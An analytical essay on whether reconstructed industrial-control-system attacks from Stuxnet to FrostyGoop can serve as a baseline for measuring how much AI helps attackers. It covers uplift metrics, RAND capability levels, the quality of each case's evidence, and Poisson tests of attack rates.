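# Can past attacks on industrial systems serve as a baseline for measuring how much AI helps attackers?

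## What a baseline for AI uplift has to measure

A cyber-physical attack is a computer intrusion meant to change or stop a physical process, such as the flow of power through a grid or the treatment of drinking water. Using code, logs, interviews and official reports, investigators have publicly reconstructed a handful of these attacks, from Stuxnet (malware found in 2010) to FrostyGoop (malware from 2024). Governments and companies now want to know how much AI helps attackers, and these cases are the obvious place to look for a baseline.

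People often claim that AI helps attackers a great deal, but they seldom give a number. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against industrial equipment. They may well be right, but they gave no figure for the expertise or time the same work took before, and without one nobody can say how large the reduction is. The size matters for utilities that no state would bother to attack. They need much stronger defences if a small criminal group can now do in a month what once took a state agency a year, but not if AI only saves the agency a week.

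### From the office network to the machine

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains these systems in terms of a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares it with a target value and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves, breakers or machines. Engineers program it from a workstation, and operators monitor the process on screens. Many plants also connect their control systems to the company network so that business staff can track production.

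An attacker can enter the office network, much as an ordinary data thief would, and use that connection to reach the control network. The attacker then learns how the plant runs before causing a physical effect. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides this sequence into an intrusion that resembles espionage and a later phase in which the attacker develops, tests and delivers the attack proper. Some attackers can skip much of the intrusion because some plants leave control equipment open to the internet.

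Attacks on industrial systems differ from other hacking because they require process knowledge, an understanding of how a particular plant works that is good enough to predict the physical effect of a command. An attacker who can open a valve may not know whether opening it will flood a basement, trip a safety system or do nothing. Assante and Lee argue that an attacker who wants predictable damage must study the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety system, and must then test the attack on similar or identical equipment. The physical effect can therefore come long after the break-in. Crude disruption is much easier than manipulating a process to produce a chosen effect. Attacks on water plants, for example, can vary widely in difficulty, so the effort behind one is a poor guide to the effort behind another.

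The division into stages also limits how much AI can reduce the total effort. If one stage takes a share *f* of the effort, and AI makes that stage *s* times quicker without affecting the others, the total falls to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original size. For example, if breaking in takes 30% of the work and AI speeds it up tenfold, the total falls to 73%, which makes the whole attack about 1.4 times quicker. Even if AI made the break-in instantaneous, the total would only fall to 70%. So a baseline needs figures for each stage, or at least for the stages that take the most effort. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Rodriguez and colleagues in which experts identify the steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and the researchers then measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

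### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in cost, skill, time or chance of success that access to AI gives an attacker, compared with the same attacker attempting the same task without it. Uplift in time is naturally written as a ratio, T₀/T₁, where T₀ is how long the task takes without AI and T₁ is how long it takes with AI. A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 4 means the work takes a quarter as long. Uplift in cost is likewise C₀/C₁.

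AI's effect on the probability of success, from p₀ without it to p₁ with it, can be measured as the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀, and the two can rank the same cases in opposite order. An attacker whose chances rise from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and a difference of 4 percentage points, while one whose chances rise from 50% to 90% has a ratio of only 1.8 but a difference of 40 points. If the attacker never succeeds without AI, the ratio is undefined because p₀ is zero, and only the difference can be used. Absolute beginners attacking an industrial plant may well have a p₀ close to zero, in which case a few chance successes in the pre-AI group will change the ratio greatly.

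Cost and probability also combine. An attacker who can keep trying, at a cost *c* per attempt and with the same chance *p* each time, needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success, and so pays *c*/*p*. The uplift in cost per success is then (c₀/c₁) × (p₁/p₀). AI that halves the cost of an attempt and doubles its chances makes a success four times cheaper. (Real attempts are not so independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders.)

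The quantities with the subscript 0 make up the baseline, which estimates what an attack takes, or how often it happens, without AI. The baseline is meant to approximate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same period and conditions if the attacker had lacked AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a real attack, but an experiment can come close to it by giving the same task to a second group without AI. *Beyond Automation* (2026) did this with 40 people in a study of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. It matched the participants in pairs and randomly assigned them to work with one particular AI coding agent or with no language model. Access to the model was the only systematic difference between the groups, so a gap in their results estimates uplift for that tool and those people.

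*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a biosecurity study, uses a fuller design that compares novices without AI, novices with AI, experts, and models working alone. The difference between the two novice groups is the uplift. The comparison with experts is useful because a novice may improve a great deal and still fall far short of a professional. Comparing novices who use AI with models working alone shows whether the human contributes anything.

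Many tests of AI on industrial targets measure what AI can do, not how much it helps an attacker. The security company Frenos had ten AI models plan attacks on industrial systems, in 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Uplift can't be calculated from the reported results because they don't include human planners working without AI. If a competent engineer would also succeed 90% of the time, AI doesn't improve that engineer's chances, though it may save time, but it could greatly improve the chances of hobbyists who would succeed only 1% of the time without it.

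### Cheaper, faster, less skilled, more frequent

People who say AI lowers the barriers to attacking industrial systems usually combine several claims. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) collects a fair sample of them from specialists. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said that working on a single obscure target takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM", which is a claim about money and speed. Samuel Linares of Accenture described people who know nothing about OT doing dangerous things in it, which is a claim about skill. Doc McConnell of Finite State expected routine attacks to become more numerous and faster. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and each would need a different baseline.

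Cost and speed are the measures most likely to change independently. Elapsed time is the calendar time between two events in an attack, while effort is the hours people worked. AI may halve the effort without shortening the elapsed time if the attacker still has to wait months for test equipment. A group that runs many AI agents at once might instead finish sooner but spend more money.

Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers of the same skill with and without AI. A beginner with AI may be slower and spend more than an expert did without it, but the uplift for that beginner is still large if they would certainly have failed without AI. Comparing a beginner using AI in 2026 with the specialists behind an older attack instead tests whether AI can replace expertise.

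The frequency of successful attacks depends on more than their difficulty. The expected number in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates these three factors separately, along with the damage per success. It also distinguishes a better chance of success from a larger number of attacks and from the ability to reach better-defended victims. A war can multiply attempts without making any attack easier, and attacks can become much easier but remain rare if few people want to carry them out. Whether the number of incidents rises or stays flat is therefore weak evidence about uplift.

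### A scale for skill

To say that AI lets less capable attackers do what only capable ones could do before, we need a way to rank attackers by capability. RAND, a US research organisation, published such a ranking in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. It has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, and the table gives their main figures. Each level describes one kind of operation and also covers operations that are roughly as capable or less capable.

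| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
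| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, and the steps between them are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. How much AI helps attackers by moving them up one level therefore depends heavily on the level they start from.

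Another weakness of the scale for industrial attacks is that it combines staff, money, time, infrastructure and prior access into a single ranking and does not rate process knowledge separately. A retired plant engineer with $1,000 and little hacking skill would rank low, but may already have the process knowledge that an experienced criminal group lacks. The levels are still useful for stating a claim about skill precisely enough to test, but they cannot show which kind of skill AI has supplied.

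### When a past attack can serve as the "before"

A reconstructed case is a valid baseline only to the extent that it resembles the counterfactual. The task must be the same, with the same starting point and the same end. Frenos gave its models information about the targets and asked for plans. A historical attacker had to gather that information and also carry out the plan, so the test should not be compared with the length of the whole historical operation.

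The targets must also be comparable in their equipment, defences and exposure to the internet, and the attackers must have comparable resources apart from AI. The five agencies' advisory lists public information and freely available industrial software among the materials that attackers combined with AI, and an attacker without AI would have had those as well. Attackers' motives can also change between the periods being compared. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes the industrial security company Dragos on groups that now study control loops to learn how to disrupt them, which Dragos calls the removal of "the last practical barrier" before physical consequences. Dragos took this as a sign of the orders those groups receive. An analyst who compared their work with that of ten years ago and attributed the whole difference to AI would count the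 effect of new orders as uplift.

A baseline must measure the attackers' effort, in hours or money, and specify which effort it counts. RAND points out that a state with tools and infrastructure already in place spends far less on one more attack than on developing the full capability. Either figure can serve as the baseline, as long as the figure with AI counts the same kinds of effort. The baseline should also include failed and abandoned attempts, since the effort per success depends on them. The earlier attackers must also have made negligible or no use of AI, which is how Murray, Quarks and colleagues define their baseline. If those attackers already had some help from a chatbot, the comparison will understate what AI contributes.

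In an invented example, the same test result gives an uplift of anywhere from 22.5 to 1, depending on how the baseline is calculated. A team with AI prepares an attack on a plant's pumps in 400 hours of work. For the baseline, an analyst takes a published attack in which twelve months passed between break-in and effect, assumes five people worked on it full time at 1,800 hours a year, and gets 9,000 hours, which makes the uplift 22.5. The attackers' own records later show that three people worked on the attack now and then, for 1,200 hours in all, which lowers the uplift to 3. The records also mention two earlier attempts, each abandoned after 600 hours. With those included, one success took 2,400 hours and the uplift is 6, provided the 400 hours also include any failures on the AI side. But the organisers of the test had given their team a full explanation of how the plant works, which the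 original attackers had spent 800 of their 1,200 hours working out. For the part of the task that both teams did, the successful attack took 400 hours, so the uplift is 1, which means the AI saved no time.

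## What the published cases record about time, skill and cost

Eight cases are the best candidates for a baseline. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Attackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, and in Kyiv a year later with malware called Industroyer (or CrashOverride). In 2017 the Triton malware tripped the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, caused another Ukrainian power cut in October 2022, and FrostyGoop left part of Lviv without heating in January 2024. The other two did no physical harm. Ukrainian defenders foiled Industroyer2, a successor to Industroyer, in April 2022. That same month, US agencies and security companies exposed Pipedream, a toolkit for attacking several makes of industrial controller, before anyone had used it.

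This list includes cases in which outsiders prepared a deliberate attack on a physical process through its control equipment, investigators have published a technical account of the code or the intrusion, and the case came to light between 2010 and 2024. Failed attacks are included because they belong in the baseline too. The list ends in 2024 to exclude attackers who may have had a lot of help from AI. The selection still involves some judgement, and one could argue for adding a few more incidents, mostly brief tampering with controllers exposed to the internet.

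A looser rule would add Havex, malware that collects information about industrial networks. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, cite a report that it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014. Havex's operators were apparently after information, so the time they spent is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to plan a shutdown. Miller, Staves and colleagues (2021), in *Looking Back to Look Forward*, include far more cases. They describe 43 attacks since 1988, including sabotage by disgruntled employees and ordinary viruses that reached control systems by chance. In one, a fourteen-year-old in Łódź, Poland, derailed four trams in 2008 with a modified television remote control, after months of reconnaissance.

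The evidence for these extra cases is often thin. In 2009 a man tampered with the heating and ventilation system of the Texas hospital where he worked. Miller and colleagues describe him as a security guard, but *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge*, by Kempinski, Sciancalepore and colleagues, calls him a janitor. When academic surveys disagree on a fact this basic, there is little hope of learning how many hours he spent on the attack.

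### Grading the figures

Even for the eight cases, the figures vary greatly in quality. A measured figure comes directly from evidence, such as a server log, a registration date or a count of customers without power. An inferred figure is one that an analyst worked out from such evidence, or that an official or witness gave when the evidence is not public. A guessed figure has no published method.

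Much of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), the security company Symantec's analysis of the malware. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, combines analysis of the code with what he could find out about the plant at Natanz. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant investigated how the malware got into the plant. NL Times reported its findings in *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), and SecurityWeek later did so in *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*.

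The usual reference for the 2015 blackout is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and a security training institute (SANS). Most figures for the later cases come from the security companies ESET, FireEye, Mandiant and Dragos, and from the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team (CERT-UA).

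| Case | Physical result | Earliest known access | Date of effect | Team size, development time or money | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges lost (inferred) | About September 2007 (inferred) | No single date; problems visible in 2009 (inferred) | Core team of 5–10 for six months (inferred); about $10 million (guessed); $1–2 billion (guessed) | Symantec; Langner; NL Times; SecurityWeek |
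| Ukraine 2015 | 225,000 customers without power for several hours (measured) | June 2015 or earlier (inferred) | 23 December 2015 (measured) | None established | E-ISAC and SANS |
| Industroyer | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour (measured) | No agreed date | 17 December 2016 (measured) | None established | ESET |
| Triton | Plant shutdowns without lasting damage (measured) | Between 2014 and May 2017, depending on the account (inferred) | June and August 2017 (measured) | None established | FireEye; US prosecutors; press reports |
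| Industroyer2 | None; defenders foiled it | February 2022 or earlier (inferred) | Planned for 8 April 2022 (measured) | Code dated 23 March 2022, about two weeks before the planned attack (measured) | ESET; CERT-UA |
| Pipedream | None; caught before use | No known victim | None | None established | US agencies; Dragos; Mandiant |
| Sandworm, October 2022 | Power cut of undisclosed size | June 2022 or earlier (inferred) | 10 October 2022 (measured) | As little as two months to develop the industrial part (inferred) | Mandiant |
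| FrostyGoop | Over 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days (measured) | 17 April 2023 (inferred) | 22 January 2024 (measured) | None established | Dragos |

Stuxnet is the only case with published figures for both staff and money. Published accounts of the other cases can differ even on basic facts. Cary and Cebul write that the 2016 attack left Kyiv without power for several hours, while ESET reports about one hour.

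### Stuxnet's team and budget

The most familiar estimate of Stuxnet's development effort is five to ten people for six months. Symantec gave this estimate when announcing its Stuxnet dossier, and it covered only the core developers. It excluded quality assurance, management, the people who would have built test systems to mirror the target, and those who ran the servers that controlled the malware. Symantec was more cautious in the November 2010 version of the dossier, writing that the full cycle "may have taken" six months, in a scenario it called "only speculation driven by the technical features of Stuxnet". The analysts had only the finished code, which was very large, had few bugs and required several kinds of specialist. They inferred from it how many programmers the work would take, so the estimate is not very firm.

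If everyone worked full time, the estimate comes to 30 to 60 person-months, or 4,500 to 9,000 hours at 1,800 hours a year. The security writer Bruce Schneier mentioned other estimates of eight to ten people over six months, which would raise the lower end to 48 person-months.

Symantec's analysts also did not yet know how old the project was, because their earliest sample dated from June 2009. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues later described an older version in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Records show that someone submitted it to a public malware scanner in November 2007 and that its control servers used domain names registered in November 2005. The code of the older and newer versions differs so much that McDonald and colleagues suspected different developers. They also knew of further versions that nobody has recovered.

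Six months can therefore describe the work on one version at most. If the same five to ten people had worked for the 53 months from the registration of the servers to the April 2010 version, the total would be 22 to 44 person-years instead of 2.5 to 5. That estimate would be no better founded, because nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on it in any given year. The Langner Group inferred from the code that the control-system developers had separate sub-units, two of which it named after the types of controller they attacked, but this does not give a headcount.

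Estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011) reported Ralph Langner's view that Stuxnet probably cost about $10 million to develop. SecurityWeek gives $1 billion to $2 billion, a range that Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, reportedly mentioned to one of de Volkskrant's sources. Two prominent malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted this third-hand figure. The security blogger Graham Cluley wrote in *Stuxnet* that he found it hard to take a cost of over a billion dollars seriously without an explanation of the calculation. Neither estimate has a published method, so both are guesses.

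The cost estimates may also count different things. Langner's $10 million divided by Symantec's 2.5 to 5 person-years is $2 million to $4 million per person-year, far more than programmers earn. If both estimates are roughly right, Langner's figure must cover much more than the core developers' pay. An estimate in the billions could cover a whole intelligence operation of which the malware was only one part.

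Stuxnet's level on RAND's scale of operational capacity depends on which estimate of the resources behind it is used. Five to ten people working for six months looks like OC3, the level of a cybercrime syndicate, but $10 million is the ceiling of OC4, and $1 billion is the ceiling of OC5. If AI enabled a criminal syndicate to repeat Stuxnet, an analyst could report a rise of zero, one or two levels, depending on which estimate they accepted.

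Symantec's estimate probably leaves out the most expensive parts. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working cascade (a linked group of centrifuges) containing real uranium hexafluoride gas, because empty centrifuges react quite differently. He also estimates that hiding the attack accounted for well over half of the development cost, but this is also a guess, since he does not explain how he arrived at it.

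In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) identifies intelligence as the main expense. Engineers pass on much of their knowledge of a plant without writing it down, so an attacker needs spies as well as access to the plant's computers. The reporting on Natanz fits this argument. According to NL Times, an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch intelligence service entered the complex several times and collected information that the attackers used to adapt the malware. SecurityWeek reports de Volkskrant's later finding that the service had recruited a Dutch engineer for the job in 2005. The two reports disagree about who the agent was, and neither gives a cost for the agent's work.

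The benefit to the attackers is equally uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* used international inspectors' data to examine a possible loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the largest number installed. Langner cautions that the problems recorded in the inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He puts the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at two years, while Slayton puts it at less than three months. Any estimate of the cost per month of delay is therefore doubtful, because both the total cost and the length of the delay are uncertain.

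Slayton used Stuxnet to argue that physical sabotage can cost the attacker more than the defender. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is "likely an outlier" and a poor foundation for such an argument. The objection applies equally to using Stuxnet as a baseline for AI uplift, but the other seven cases have even fewer figures for effort.

### Months inside the network

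For those cases, the nearest thing to a figure for effort is usually the time between break-in and physical effect. For the 2015 attack in Ukraine, that was about six months, according to most accounts. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) wrote that the attackers first got into the companies' office networks "at least six months" before the blackout, by sending deceptive emails to staff. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary, gives "approximately six months". "At least" makes six months a minimum, so an analyst who treats it as the actual duration may set the baseline too low.

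These accounts also rely on much the same information. E-ISAC and SANS compiled their report largely from public sources. US officials conducted interviews in Ukraine but did not independently review the technical evidence, according to NDTV's *Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid*, which attributes the six-month figure to a spokesperson, Anna Dudka. The date of access counts as inferred because the publications that repeat it did not each establish it independently. The physical effect is much better documented. *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack* (Lemos, 2016) reports that the attack hit three power companies, about 27 substations and 225,000 customers.

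How long the Triton attack took depends on what counts as access. The malware caused a shutdown at the Saudi plant in June 2017 and another in August. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2019 that the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014. FireEye, which investigated the attack, wrote the same year that the intruders had spent almost a year in the victim's networks before they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety system. A US indictment, made public in 2022, dates the hacking of the refinery to between May and September 2017. These accounts can all be true if they refer to different networks or phases, but a baseline for the time from access to the August shutdown could then be three years or three months.

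Triton's attackers also failed, as far as anyone can tell. Cary and Cebul explain that an error in the malware made the safety system shut the plant down, and that the attackers could otherwise have gone on to cause physical damage. Any interval an analyst chooses therefore measures the time up to that error, and nobody knows how much more work success would have taken.

The FrostyGoop case has a more detailed timeline. Dragos reported in July 2024 that the intruders had possibly entered the heating company's network on 17 April 2023. The heating failed after their attack on 22 January 2024, 280 days after that possible entry. Dragos described only short bursts of activity between those dates, in April and then in November and December. The intruders may have spent the gap preparing the attack on their own computers, working on other victims, or waiting. Ukrainian cities generally heat their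 flats from about mid-October to April, so attackers who were ready in mid-May would have had to wait five months before an attack could cut off anyone's heating.

The published dates are therefore a very poor guide to effort. They fit one person working full time for three weeks, which is about 120 hours, but also five people working full time for all 280 days, which is about 6,900 hours at 1,800 hours a year each. The second total is more than fifty times the first.

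Elapsed time does not consistently rise with difficulty either. Cary and Cebul wrote in 2020 that past attackers had needed to stay on target for as long as seven months. The interval for FrostyGoop was longer, although it was one of the simplest attacks on the list. The known minimum for Industroyer2 is about five weeks.

### What investigators rarely publish

The attackers' hours and wages are missing for all eight cases. Investigators reconstruct attacks mainly to help other companies defend themselves, and defenders have little use for those figures. The reasons for delays are usually missing too. A group may have access and working tools for months before it receives an order to strike, and code and network logs are unlikely to contain that order.

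Failed attempts come to light only when they leave traces. Cary and Cebul report that the malware used in Kyiv in 2016 also tried and failed to disrupt the grid's protection features. Analysts could learn this because they had the code. Defenders caught Industroyer2 and Pipedream. But an attacker who spends half a year on a plant, makes no progress and gives up may leave nothing to find.

Some costs are also shared by several operations. Researchers at Symantec and Kaspersky concluded that Stuxnet and Duqu, another piece of malware, came from a common software platform. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet cyberweapon looks to be one on a production line, researchers say* likens the platform to a car factory that builds different models from shared parts. An analyst must therefore decide how much of the platform's cost to assign to each operation. Industroyer raises the same problem,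 because two of its modules relied on information from the 2015 attack. Counting only the work done in 2016 would understate the cost of the second blackout, while adding the whole cost of the first would overstate it.

A longer list of incidents doesn't fill these gaps. Kempinski and colleagues collected 190 attacks on industrial systems from 1988 to 2022 to find out what skills each had required. They had to drop 101 at the start because no public account explained how the attackers had moved from one system to another, which is much more basic information than hours or wages.

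### From Stuxnet to FrostyGoop

Attacks on physical processes appear to have become much easier between Stuxnet and FrostyGoop. Stuxnet's makers had to reach equipment inside a guarded nuclear plant, wear out its centrifuges gradually and make the damage look like ordinary breakdowns. The attackers who used FrostyGoop broke into a municipal heating company in Lviv and interfered with its controllers through a protocol that many manufacturers use. Their attack was over within two days, and they did not need to disguise it as a fault.

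AI probably had little to do with the fall in difficulty. The cases from October 2022 and earlier predate ChatGPT. The Lviv intrusion began about five months after its release, so the attackers may have had some help from a chatbot, but no public account of the attack mentions any. There is no measured figure for the effort behind either Stuxnet or FrostyGoop, so the fall in difficulty is inferred from the targets and the code and can't be expressed as a ratio of hours or dollars.

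Smaller aims explain a good part of the difference in cost. If Langner is right that hiding the attack took well over half of Stuxnet's development cost, an openly destructive version would have cost less than half as much, with no improvement in anyone's tools or skills. Based on Langner's figure of $10 million for the total, the saving would be more than $5 million, though both the total and the share spent on hiding the attack are guesses.

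Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges became easier to build during the campaign while its method of spreading became more elaborate, although the target was the same plant and the sponsors were probably the same. The earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and fed the operators false readings, and the later one mainly changed the speed of the rotors. Langner considers the first attack about ten times as complex as the second and suspects that the attackers had become less worried about discovery. The later version also spread much more aggressively, using several previously unknown flaws in Windows.

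Easier targets are another part of the explanation. Langner predicted in 2013 that Stuxnet's imitators would avoid plants like Natanz and choose civilian infrastructure, which is easier to reach and more standardised. An engineer who knows the control system of one power station can apply most of that knowledge to another station that uses the same system. Cary and Cebul are less worried about standardisation, because two factories that make the same goods may arrange their control systems quite differently, so an attack built for one would need changes to work on the other.

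The cases give each side some support. Crude disruption of common equipment worked in Lviv. The more ambitious parts of Industroyer (2016) and Triton (2017) failed, although capable groups had prepared them. If precise or lasting damage had become easy by then, those groups should have managed it.

Some of the fall is real, because the same task came to require less skill. In 2022 a group called SiegedSec attacked industrial systems with ready-made modules from a public hacking toolkit. Kempinski and colleagues think the group probably could not have done so without those modules. They judged that someone with basic computer skills and no industrial knowledge could have carried out 18 of the 47 attacks left after all their exclusions. They did not claim that such people had carried out all 18, since experts can also use simple tools.

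Those 18 attacks also undermine the idea that attacks have become steadily easier since Stuxnet. Attacks of this kind occurred regularly from 2009, before Stuxnet was publicly known, and the boy in Łódź derailed trams in 2008. A list that began with him would seem to show attacks becoming harder. Stuxnet was an exceptionally difficult operation, so most of the apparent fall in difficulty between it and FrostyGoop probably comes from easier targets and smaller aims, and less of it from better tools and shared knowledge.

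FrostyGoop is therefore a much fairer comparison than Stuxnet for an AI-assisted attempt to cut off a town's heating, but its 280 days can't be used in place of the missing figure for hours worked. For a team with AI that prepared a similar attack in 100 hours of work, the uplift would be 1.2 if the original took 120 hours and 69 if it took 6,900.

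## What can be calculated from so few and so selected cases

Even without knowing how many hours the attackers worked, an analyst can count the cases, look at who succeeded and measure the time between known dates. These calculations are easy, but they depend on assumptions that the public record often can't support, and different assumptions give quite different results.

### How far the rate would have to rise

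Eight cases in the fifteen years from 2010 to 2024 average 0.53 a year. The usual model for such a count is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* events in *t* years is e^(−λt)(λt)^k/k!. With only eight events, chance can shift the estimate considerably, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.23 to 1.05 a year. If the true rate were 0.23, there would be a 2.5% chance of eight or more cases in fifteen years, and if it were 1.05, there would be a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer.

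Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next three years bring five cases, about three times the old rate. The total would then be thirteen cases in eighteen years. If the rate had never changed, each case would have had a 3 in 18 chance of falling in the last three years, and the chance of at least five of the thirteen doing so would be about 0.051. This is the p-value of a one-sided test of "no increase", and it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Six cases would give about 0.019. Six cases in three years is two a year, so the rate would have to rise almost fourfold to provide evidence of an increase by the usual standard.

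The test has to allow for uncertainty in the old rate of 0.53, which is an estimate from eight events. An analyst who treated that rate as exact would get a p-value of 0.024 for five cases and report an increase.

A real increase could also go unnoticed. If AI doubled the rate, the chance of six or more cases in a three-year period would be only about 10%. Even a fivefold rise would bring that chance to only about 81%.

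Passing the test would not show that AI was the cause either. Four of the eight cases fall in 2022–2024, the last three of the fifteen years. The same test, applied to those three years against the twelve before them, gives a p-value of 0.056, although AI probably had little to do with those attacks. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a much more obvious explanation. The p-value also overstates the evidence for an increase, because the period was picked after the fact for being busy. Five of the eight cases took place in Ukraine, so the cases were hardly independent events at a constant rate, and the true uncertainty is wider than the Poisson interval.

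### How the inclusion rule moves the result

The rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past events that an analyst chooses as comparable. The table repeats the calculation for several reference classes. Its last two columns give the number of cases in three years that would bring the p-value below 0.05 and the corresponding rise in the rate.

| Rule | Cases | Rate per year (95% interval) | Cases needed in three years | Rise in rate |
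|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the five Ukrainian cases | 3 in 15 years | 0.20 (0.04–0.58) | 4 | 6.7 times |
| Only attacks with a physical effect | 6 in 15 years | 0.40 (0.15–0.87) | 5 | 4.2 times |
| The eight cases | 8 in 15 years | 0.53 (0.23–1.05) | 6 | 3.8 times |
| The eight cases and Havex | 9 in 15 years | 0.60 (0.27–1.14) | 6 | 3.3 times |
| The list by Miller and colleagues | 43 in about 33 years | 1.30 (0.94–1.76) | 9 | 2.3 times |

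A longer list makes a smaller rise detectable, but the cases on it have less in common. The accidental virus infections that Miller and colleagues list, for example, are little help in estimating how often deliberate sabotage occurs. Researchers also differ widely in what they include. Earlier academic lists that Miller and colleagues reviewed contained only 15, 20 and 23 attacks.

Events since 2024 show how much the rule matters. In December 2025 attackers hit wind and solar sites and two heating plants in Poland. Ciobanu's *Sweden blames pro-Russian group for cyberattack last year on its energy infrastructure* also lists a Danish water utility, a Norwegian dam and a Swedish heating plant, all of which became public in 2025 or 2026. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of an attack on a small British plant.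 In autumn 2026 attackers interfered with shop refrigeration in several European countries.

That makes six incidents in about two years, if the refrigeration attacks count as one, compared with eight in the previous fifteen. The difference gives a p-value of about 0.003, but the two counts follow different rules. Incidents were included in the eight only if there was a published technical account of the code or the intrusion, while most of the six rest on official statements or press reports. The Polish campaign clearly meets the stricter rule. If it is the only one that does, the recent count is one and the p-value is 0.68. An analyst who prefers the looser rule has to apply it to 2010–2024 as well, which would add many incidents to the baseline.

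The unit of counting matters just as much. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a French broadcaster's figures of about 300 shops in two chains and fewer than 100 in a third. This could be counted as one attack or nearly 400. Counting shops would violate the Poisson model's assumption of independence, since the same attackers reached all of them through the same make of controller. Counting campaigns avoids that problem, but if AI mainly helps attackers to reach more sites at once, the number of campaigns could stay flat while the number of victims rises steeply.

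### When nobody has succeeded without AI

If no low-skilled attacker had ever achieved a physical effect, the observed baseline chance of success, p₀, would be zero and the uplift ratio p₁/p₀ would be undefined. Some analysts avoid dividing by zero by adding a small number to each count, but the result then depends mostly on the number they add. For example, if none of 20 people succeed without AI and 4 of 20 succeed with it, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 4.5/0.5, or 9, while adding 0.1 gives 4.1/0.1, or 41.

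The "rule of three" is a better approach. It gives an upper bound on the true chance of success when *n* independent attempts have all failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*. The chance of success is therefore probably below 10% after thirty failures in a row, and probably below 1% after three hundred.

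An upper bound on p₀ gives a lower bound on uplift, the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the probability that attackers with AI succeed. Since p₀ is at most 3/*n* after *n* failed attempts without AI, uplift is at least *n*p₁/3. If a test puts p₁ at 20%, uplift is at least 2 after 30 failed attempts and at least 200 after 3,000. After six, the lower bound is 0.4, which is compatible with AI making attackers less likely to succeed. The bound therefore depends on the number of failed attempts, which nobody knows. Amateurs who gave up after an evening don't report it, and their intended victims may never have noticed.

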